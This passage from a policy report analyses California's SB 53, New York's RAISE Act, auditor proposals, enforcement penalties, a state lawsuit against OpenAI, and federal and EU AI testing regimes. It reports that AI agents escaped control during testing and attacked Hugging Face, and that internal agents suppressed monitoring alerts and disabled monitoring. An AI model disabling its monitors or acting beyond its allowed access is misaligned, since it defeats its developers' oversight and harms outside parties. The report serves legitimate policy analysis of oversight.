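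New York has begun to build some technical expertise of its own, outside the RAISE Act. On 10 November, Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026). It brings together more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions around the state and use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million computing consortium. The interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. When Hochul first announced the centre in January, the state university system put its initial funding at $30 million from private donors and $25 million from the state (SUNY, 2026).

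The scientists will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). They will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. DIGIT is a small office led by a compliance lawyer, and it will need technical help to recognize when a framework's test is too easy or its threshold is meaningless.

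Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls this the first state-run AI testing programme in the country, but notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists could ask a released chatbot for help with a dangerous task and compare the answers with the developer's transparency report. They could not have tested the unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A company could give them access to such a model, as some do for CAISI, but the RAISE Act wouldn't require it.

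### The Carnegie report on implementing SB 53

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Regulating a fast-changing technology too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 instead relies on companies' expertise, and governments can use the evidence companies disclose to decide what to require.

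This is a good defence of a law with few substantive rules, but it holds only if the evidence reaches people who can use it. The most revealing documents are confidential, Cal OES probably can't send internal-use summaries to the legislature, and the annual report will be anonymized. Legislators could write the next law with little more information than they had for this one.

The Carnegie report also says SB 53's approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That overstates what the statute does, because it gives Cal OES reports but no way to test them. The report's recommendations suggest that much of the verification system has yet to be built. It urges California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the organisations and methods that could check a developer's claims, and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take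 over the work of developing better AI. It also lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape the law for years. Cal OES could much more easily compare a company's conduct with a precise framework than with a vague one.

Some of that expertise has moved into government. Michael Chen, who worked on the report at the University of Oxford, has since joined Cal OES. But AI companies are recruiting from the same small group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also contributed to the report and co-led Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI.

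### California's auditor laws

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws meant to make outside checks more credible. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent safety assessors, officially called independent verification organisations. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors, who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. An auditor could therefore examine whether a developer is complying with SB 53, a question Bauer-Kahan has raised.

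The developer would have to agree to an independent audit first. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* has a misleading title, because the two laws set standards for auditors but don't appear to make any frontier developer hire one. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that when Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to speed up both laws, he also asked for advice on how to require independent verification of safety frameworks. That request strongly suggests the new laws don't already require it.

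Standards for auditors are still useful when audits are voluntary. Customers and investors who read that an outside expert has approved a model currently can't easily tell whether the reviewer was rigorous or friendly to the company. A register with real standards would help them, and companies might then compete to have their models checked, although those most in need of an audit have the least reason to ask for one.

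According to The Paypers, Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes duties similar to those in California and New York, and also requires independent audits of safety compliance. The audits are reportedly annual and due to start in 2028. A developer covered by all three laws may therefore face its first compulsory audit in Illinois, and California and New York could benefit if the auditor's findings became public.

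| Measure | Position in November 2026 | Would a frontier developer have to undergo an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in 2027 | Yes |
| Recommendations to Newsom | Proposal | Yes |
| New York's "RAISE Act 2.0" | Proposal | Yes |

### Proposals for compulsory audits

Newsom's September order asked for recommendations to fill several gaps in SB 53. An independent verification organisation would work permanently inside frontier developers' laboratories. Outside experts would verify the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

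On 18 November, Newsom released the recommendations of a four-person expert group, which include giving the state the power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the group also wants the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours, instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

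Under these proposals, an auditor working inside OpenAI in May 2026 might have seen the agents' message board as soon as the company's staff did. The outcome would then have depended on whether the auditor had to tell the state and felt free to do so. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with those companies.

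To address that problem, the expert group would have the state license auditors, with the power to revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a company couldn't choose the one it expected to be most lenient. Assignment seems more promising, because the state may be reluctant to revoke a licence if only a few organisations in the world can test a frontier model properly.

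An auditor's independence is not enough if the company can limit what the auditor examines, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack. For a compulsory audit, the state would therefore need to set the scope and give the auditor a right to see logs and interview staff.

It would also cost more than the current system. The expert group suggests a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, to help fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The surcharge makes more sense if audits are compulsory, because companies could otherwise avoid it by not having an audit.

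*New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposed successor to the RAISE Act that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop their models. The proposal could also limit the computing power available to AI companies, a limit that would probably meet far more opposition than the audits.

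California's legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations when they return on 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

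## Penalties and investigations

Outside audits are still voluntary in both states, so the main legal pressure on a large frontier developer to report is the threat of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. In California, the attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), only the attorney general can seek this penalty, so Cal OES can't fine a company that fails to report. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

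Both attorneys general can act when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send a required document, or leaves out something the law says it must contain;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

The good-faith exception for false statements doesn't cover missed incident reports. A company that honestly concluded that it didn't have to report an incident could therefore still owe a fine, although a court might set a low one.

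The final text from the New York State Senate lets the attorney general fine large frontier developers for false statements about catastrophic risk and for false claims about their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers can't be fined for false statements about catastrophic risk, and a client briefing by the law firm Davis Polk (2026) could give the impression that large developers can't be either.

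### What DIGIT can punish by itself

New York's DIGIT office can impose a penalty without going to court, but only for registration violations. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. If the statement is missing or false, DIGIT can fine the company $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It can also collect any unpaid fees.

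DIGIT depends on the attorney general to sue a developer that fails to file an incident report or internal-use summary. The RAISE Act requires DIGIT to consider passing incident reports and summaries to the attorney general, but doesn't require it to pass them on.

| Who enforces | What they can punish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general, in court | The four failures listed above | $1 million per violation |
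| New York attorney general, in court | The same four failures | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| DIGIT, after a hearing | A missing or false disclosure statement, or unpaid fees | $1,000 a day for the statement, plus any fees owed |

A company that never registered would owe DIGIT $365,000 a year, which a large developer could easily afford. But the act requires the company to send the disclosure statement, and DIGIT's penalty comes on top of any other, so the attorney general could probably also seek up to $1 million for the missing statement.

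### Can anyone else sue?

The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action, so a member of the public can't sue a developer for breaking it. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalty, and the only private claim it creates is for safety employees who suffer retaliation after reporting a danger or violation.

Californians might try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows people who have lost money or property to sue over unlawful business practices. Those practices can include violations of other statutes, and SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. No court appears to have decided whether someone could base such a claim on SB 53. Even if one could, the person would have to show that the violation caused that loss, which would be difficult if the violation was a failure to send the state a report.

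Victims of an actual accident have better options. If a frontier model's cyberattack shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer for negligence in either state and use the developer's published framework as evidence of precautions it knew it should take. The RAISE Act preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

### The fines in proportion

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figure. The table shows how long a company with that revenue and one at the $500 million threshold would each take to earn the amount of each penalty.

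| Penalty | At $500 million a year | At $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a day for a full year | 6.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| $1 million | 17.5 hours | 7.5 minutes |
| $3 million | 2.2 days | 22.5 minutes |

A company deciding whether to hide an incident would also consider its chances of getting caught:

expected fine = chance of detection × fine

If a first violation has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, the expected fine is at most $100,000, or about 45 seconds of revenue for the larger company. Legal fees and bad publicity from a report could easily cost more.

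Repeated violations could make the total penalty much larger, but neither law explains how to count them. If a company broke one promise in its framework during 80 tests, a court might find one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million in California, or 80 violations, with a maximum of $80 million. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in $80 million in about ten hours.

The RAISE Act's original maximum fines were ten times higher than the current ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Restoring them would matter to a company near the threshold but very little to OpenAI. A fine based on a share of revenue, as in the European Union, would rise as a company's revenue grew.

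### Other reasons to comply

A company that breaks these laws may fear bad publicity more than the fine. That fear gives companies the most reason to comply when a document must be published, because anyone can see whether a company has a framework. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, so customers and investors won't notice if one is missing. New York's registration system helps a little, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and people would notice if a well-known company were not on it.

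A lawsuit could also expose what the company was trying to hide. In pretrial discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal emails and risk assessments. A company that discussed an incident and decided not to report it to the state would probably have a record of that discussion. If the record showed deliberate concealment, the company could face a fraud claim under other laws, with consequences much more serious than a $1 million fine.

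Before SB 53, companies were already liable for deceiving the public. The new laws make that liability more useful by requiring companies to publish detailed safety claims, which prosecutors can compare with what the companies did. California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses older laws in a similar way.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

An early dispute over SB 53 showed how hard it can be to enforce a company's own promises. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that its own framework required.

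OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore also required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied violating the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

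Any case would depend on what the framework meant, and SB 53 doesn't say whether a court should accept the developer's interpretation or an ordinary reader's. If developers could settle every ambiguity in their own favour after a release, the duty to follow a framework would be very weak. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by clarifying the wording beforehand and publishing its reasons.

The attorney general doesn't appear to have announced any action over the allegation, so nobody has tested either interpretation in court. One benefit of compulsory publication is that The Midas Project could make a specific accusation from published documents, without inside access. But the group can't sue for the penalty, so its complaint can lead to one only if the attorney general takes it up.

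### California's investigation and lawsuit

By September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation following the Hugging Face attack and said that his office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

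SB 53 offered no easy basis for a case about the attack because Cal OES had already said that OpenAI didn't have to report it, and the law doesn't prohibit unsafe testing. Bonta instead alleged a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. Neither claim requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with the health, safety or rights of the public, and the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

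The investigation reportedly also concerned commitments that OpenAI made in 2025, when it restructured as a company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. California's attorney general supervises charities, so he has some authority over OpenAI that he doesn't have over most technology companies. But news reports on the lawsuit mention only the nuisance and unfair-competition claims.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his office's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. The alleged targets of similar attacks include government databases that hold sensitive health information. According to the Los Angeles Times'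 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from conduct he considers unlawful, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either could matter far more to the company than a fine under SB 53, which does not provide for ordering a developer to test its models more safely.

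OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. The existence of the same problem at other laboratories doesn't show that OpenAI handled it properly, although it may be relevant to whether OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable by industry standards.

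No court has ruled on the allegations. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove than the deception claim, because a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people and the best-documented attack was on a single company. The other alleged incidents, particularly those involving health data, could help Bonta show a wider danger. For the deception claim, he can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its internal records, if he can get them.

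*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. In the complaint, quoted by The Vanguard USA, Attorney General Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Members of Congress had also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. Now that Bonta has sued, his lawyers can ask a judge to order the company to produce more.

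### Could SB 53 still apply?

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued for penalties under SB 53. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that attorneys general have generally relied on broader consumer-protection laws in cases about AI agents breaking into other people's systems.

Evidence from Bonta's case could support a claim under SB 53 even if the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable. If OpenAI's framework promised safeguards or monitoring that the company didn't provide during testing, the attorney general could seek a fine for breaking the framework. If the company's assurances about oversight were misleading and concerned catastrophic risk, he could seek a second fine for making a false statement.

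OpenAI may also have had to report a more recent event. In early October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This event seems closer to the legal definition of a critical safety incident than the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were working inside the company and not in an evaluation designed to elicit deception.

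The attorney general would still have to establish that the agents used deception and that the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. But Cal OES can check its records, and if it has no report, it could ask the company why.

### New York's enforcement unit

The day after California sued OpenAI, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with its Bureau of Internet and Technology and provide technical expertise to other investigations.

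The team may be the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI, according to Legal 500. It was still recruiting lawyers in November, so it will probably have little experience of frontier AI cases when companies send their first reports. It will also enforce laws on chatbots, data security and synthetic performers in advertising. Those cases often have identifiable victims, so they could easily take priority over a case against a company that failed to submit a risk summary but hasn't visibly harmed anyone.

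The ASSET Unit and DIGIT will have to work together, because DIGIT will hold the reports and the unit will have the power to sue over missing ones. If a company missed a quarterly deadline and DIGIT didn't mention it, the unit's lawyers might never find out. DIGIT could solve that problem by regularly sending the unit a list of late or missing filings, without sharing any company's confidential assessments.

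### Finding a report that was never sent

DIGIT can use its register to notice missing internal-use summaries, but missing incident reports are much harder to find, because incidents have no schedule and often only the company knows about them.

Once New York's law takes effect, the two states could compare the reports they receive. Suppose a developer discovered a reportable incident on 1 March 2027. Its report would be due in New York by 4 March and in California by 16 March. If DIGIT forwarded its copy to Cal OES, Cal OES would know to expect a report and could contact the developer on 17 March if none had arrived. This would catch a company that forgot to report to California or interpreted the two laws differently, but not one that hid the incident from both states.

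Officials can also look for incidents in a company's own publications. OpenAI itself disclosed the disabled monitoring, and developers often describe surprising behaviour in system cards and research papers. One person at Cal OES could compare every such disclosure with the reports the state has received. This would cost little, but officials would have to do it carefully, or companies might publish less to avoid attention.

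Outsiders can reveal incidents that affect them, as Hugging Face did, and members of the public can use the states' reporting portals. But nobody outside the company would notice a model that deceived its developer on an internal network, so the best source for such incidents is probably an employee. Employees can complain anonymously to New York's attorney general, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

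States could also require each large developer to certify every quarter that it had looked for critical safety incidents and reported any it found. An executive would sign the certificate and briefly describe the search, for example how many logs staff had reviewed and which internal models they had covered. If the certificate was materially false, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the false certificate as well as for the missing report. An executive who might have to defend the certificate in court would also have a personal reason to ask questions before signing it.

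DIGIT could probably introduce these certificates under its rulemaking power. They wouldn't stop a determined liar, and a company could still interpret the definition of an incident narrowly. But at present, the state can't distinguish a developer that finds no incidents from one that never looks, because neither files a report.

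## What AI safety institutes obtain, compared with the states

Officials at Cal OES and DIGIT learn about a model mainly from what its developer writes about it. An AI safety institute can run the model, sometimes before release, but only if the developer agrees.

Among US governments, only California's appears to have legally required developers to make routine disclosures about catastrophic risk in 2026. In that sense, compulsory disclosure came through a state legislature rather than an AI safety institute. But the federal government had required similar reports in 2023, and the European Union now has stronger powers than either state. Voluntary arrangements have also produced some of the best evidence.

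### How CAISI gets access to models

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's orders, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but doesn't regulate companies.

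In August 2024, the institute announced its first research and testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

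The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the old standards would no longer limit innovators, although the centre would still ensure that commercial systems were secure. According to SSTI, CAISI became industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research. It still had to rely on voluntary agreements.

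CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It said in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, and had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

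The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026 and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although NIST's website still uses both names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's current duties include testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing foreign models and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The page lists no power to demand a model, set a deadline for receiving one or fine a company that refuses.

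### Did any federal order make testing compulsory?

The White House became more interested in testing after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials in Washington.

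Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies and then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it.

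Every step depends on the developer's cooperation. The order also expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to require a licence, permit or approval before release. No federal law passed in 2026 appears to have made testing compulsory either.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it didn't disclose the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a company has agreed to when it says it is taking part.

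The Congressional Research Service identifies three possible weaknesses in the framework: major developers may decline to participate, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The review also takes place before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so earlier, during OpenAI's own testing. A developer could therefore follow the framework and still have such an incident before the government saw the model.

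In September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and its reported terms don't appear to give any agency a right to information. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

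### Pressure from other federal powers

The federal government can still put heavy pressure on a developer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required the company to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

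A company that has seen a competitor's model taken offline may hesitate to refuse a test, so the agreements are probably less voluntary in practice than on paper. But export controls restrict who may use a model. They don't oblige a developer to report incidents or submit its next model for testing, and a company can't know in advance what would satisfy the officials who impose them.

CAISI seems to have had little influence over the June decision. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his staff appear to have tested it a few days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In this case the government had test results from its own experts but did not have to act on them.

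### What testing can add to a company's report

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI access to versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A public chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack might still be able to carry one out. Evaluators can measure that ability directly when the refusals are switched off, and then test how hard it is to get past the safeguards in the public version.

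Officials can also give every company's model the same test. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure might produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible dangerous use.

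State transparency reports don't allow this kind of comparison, because each developer chooses its own tests. If one company reports low chemical risk and another reports moderate risk, the second may have used harder questions. Scale also keeps the DualChem questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

The agreements allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part. These evaluators may know things that a company's staff don't. For example, an intelligence analyst might recognise that a model has rediscovered a secret hacking technique, where the company would see only another successful attack. Cal OES has no comparable way to judge a short written summary.

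CAISI doesn't need the developer's consent to evaluate open-weight models, which anyone can download. NIST lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Making a Chinese developer comply with a state reporting law would be much harder than downloading its model.

### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work with far more money. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer includes a federal loan that raises CAISI's funding this year from $10 million to $15 million, so both estimates imply an AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

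The UK's AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it also depends on companies' cooperation. Yet OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither lists any from CAISI, according to Transformer, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately. AISI helped the companies find specific weaknesses that a California incident report might never have mentioned.

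AISI also seems to have more influence within its own government than CAISI has. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI has comparable talent, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but it has less money and a weaker position. This suggests that some of CAISI's problems come from politics and funding, and that legal powers alone wouldn't fix them.

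SB 53 can make this voluntary testing more visible because it requires large developers to describe in their transparency reports the role that outside evaluators, such as AISI or CAISI, played in their risk assessments.

### What happens when a company or the White House says no

A developer can reduce or end an institute's access without breaking the law. Suppose a developer gives CAISI three weeks with one model, is embarrassed by the results, and offers only three days with the next. CAISI can complain or refuse a rushed test, but it can't force the developer to allow three weeks. By contrast, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't publish its framework.

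A testing agreement also does not guarantee that officials hear about accidents. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, but such support is much weaker than a legal duty to report a specified event within 72 hours. NIST has also published recommended practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, but companies are free to ignore them.

The evaluators can lose their independence too. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. His successor, Fall, left after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior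 officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while it implemented Trump's order. The pause may not have covered every report, since NIST's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released in mid-June. But the public can no longer rely on CAISI to publish its findings on American models.

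Some people think moving the centre closer to the president might bring it money and influence. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A state law is partly protected from such interference, because a governor can't cancel a disclosure requirement without the legislature.

### Earlier reports under the Defense Production Act

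The federal government arguably made frontier developers share information before state legislatures did. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require reports to the Commerce Department. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to disclose their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of safety tests.

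This was a binding federal disclosure requirement with the same compute threshold that California and New York later adopted. It went further than the state laws in one respect, because developers had to report test results, while the states require only summaries of risk assessments.

The reports went to the department that housed the AI Safety Institute, but the institute had no power to demand them. The legal duty to report came from the president's order and the older statute. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the requirement. Less than a year later, SB 53 restored compulsory reporting in the United States through a state law, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

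### The European Union's stronger powers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. The Commission gained enforcement powers over these developers in August 2026 and can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

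For a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue, while SB 53's maximum fine would equal a few minutes of revenue. The AI Act also allows the Commission to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it can check what a company reports without being invited to.

The Commission's powers come closest to combining California's legal duty with CAISI's technical access. It isn't an AI safety institute in the usual sense, because it regulates the companies it evaluates. Its powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well it will use them.

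Some of this information could eventually reach the US government. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states share confidential information with other countries that sign suitable agreements. A US agency might then learn about an American company's incident from the EU even if the company had no duty to report it in the US.

The table compares these routes. "State laws" means SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act.

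| | State laws | CAISI and UK testing agreements | 2026 federal framework | 2023 executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding until January 2025 | Binding |
| What developers hand over | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries | Models, often with fewer safeguards | Models with advanced cyber abilities | Training plans, security measures and test results | Incident reports, plus documents and model access on demand |
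| When | Fixed deadlines for most documents | By arrangement, before or after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | During development | Without undue delay after a serious incident |
| Who sees it | The public or a state office, depending on the document | The institute and evaluators from other agencies | The NSA and other federal agencies | The Commerce Department | The European Commission |
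| Sanction for refusing | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York | None | None | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Power to verify | Comparison of documents | Direct tests, with consent | Direct tests, with consent | No right to test the model | Direct tests, by legal right |

### How governments learned about AI risks in 2026

Governments learned much of the year's most important news about frontier models in ways that no AI disclosure law required. Anthropic chose to announce what Mythos Preview could do. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic two months later with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. No reporting law or testing agreement guaranteed that the federal government would receive this information, which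 came through a business contact.

| What officials learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities | Voluntary announcement by Anthropic |
| Amazon was worried about the safety of Anthropic's models | Direct contact with the Treasury Secretary |
| GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable had particular vulnerabilities | Testing by the UK institute under voluntary arrangements |
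| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Announcements by Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| How large developers say they manage catastrophic risk | Frameworks required by SB 53 |
| What risks developers found in their own use of models | Confidential summaries required by SB 53, if developers sent them |

SB 53 was most useful for obtaining regular documents, such as frameworks, and less useful for warning officials about new dangers. Even the frameworks weren't entirely new information, since most of the leading companies had published something similar before the law.

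This list is biased towards voluntary publication because announcements are easy to see. CAISI may have learned a great deal from its more than 40 evaluations without publishing it, and Cal OES may have received an alarming internal-use summary that it must keep confidential. Nobody outside government can calculate what share of officials' knowledge came from each source.

Voluntary disclosures are also made under different circumstances. Anthropic publicly disclosed Mythos Preview before an outsider had forced it to. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had publicly reported it, so its disclosure is weak evidence that companies will report accidents nobody else has noticed.

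The federal government would have known less in 2026 if it had relied only on state disclosure laws, but companies may stop volunteering bad news.

### The case for a federal institute with legal powers

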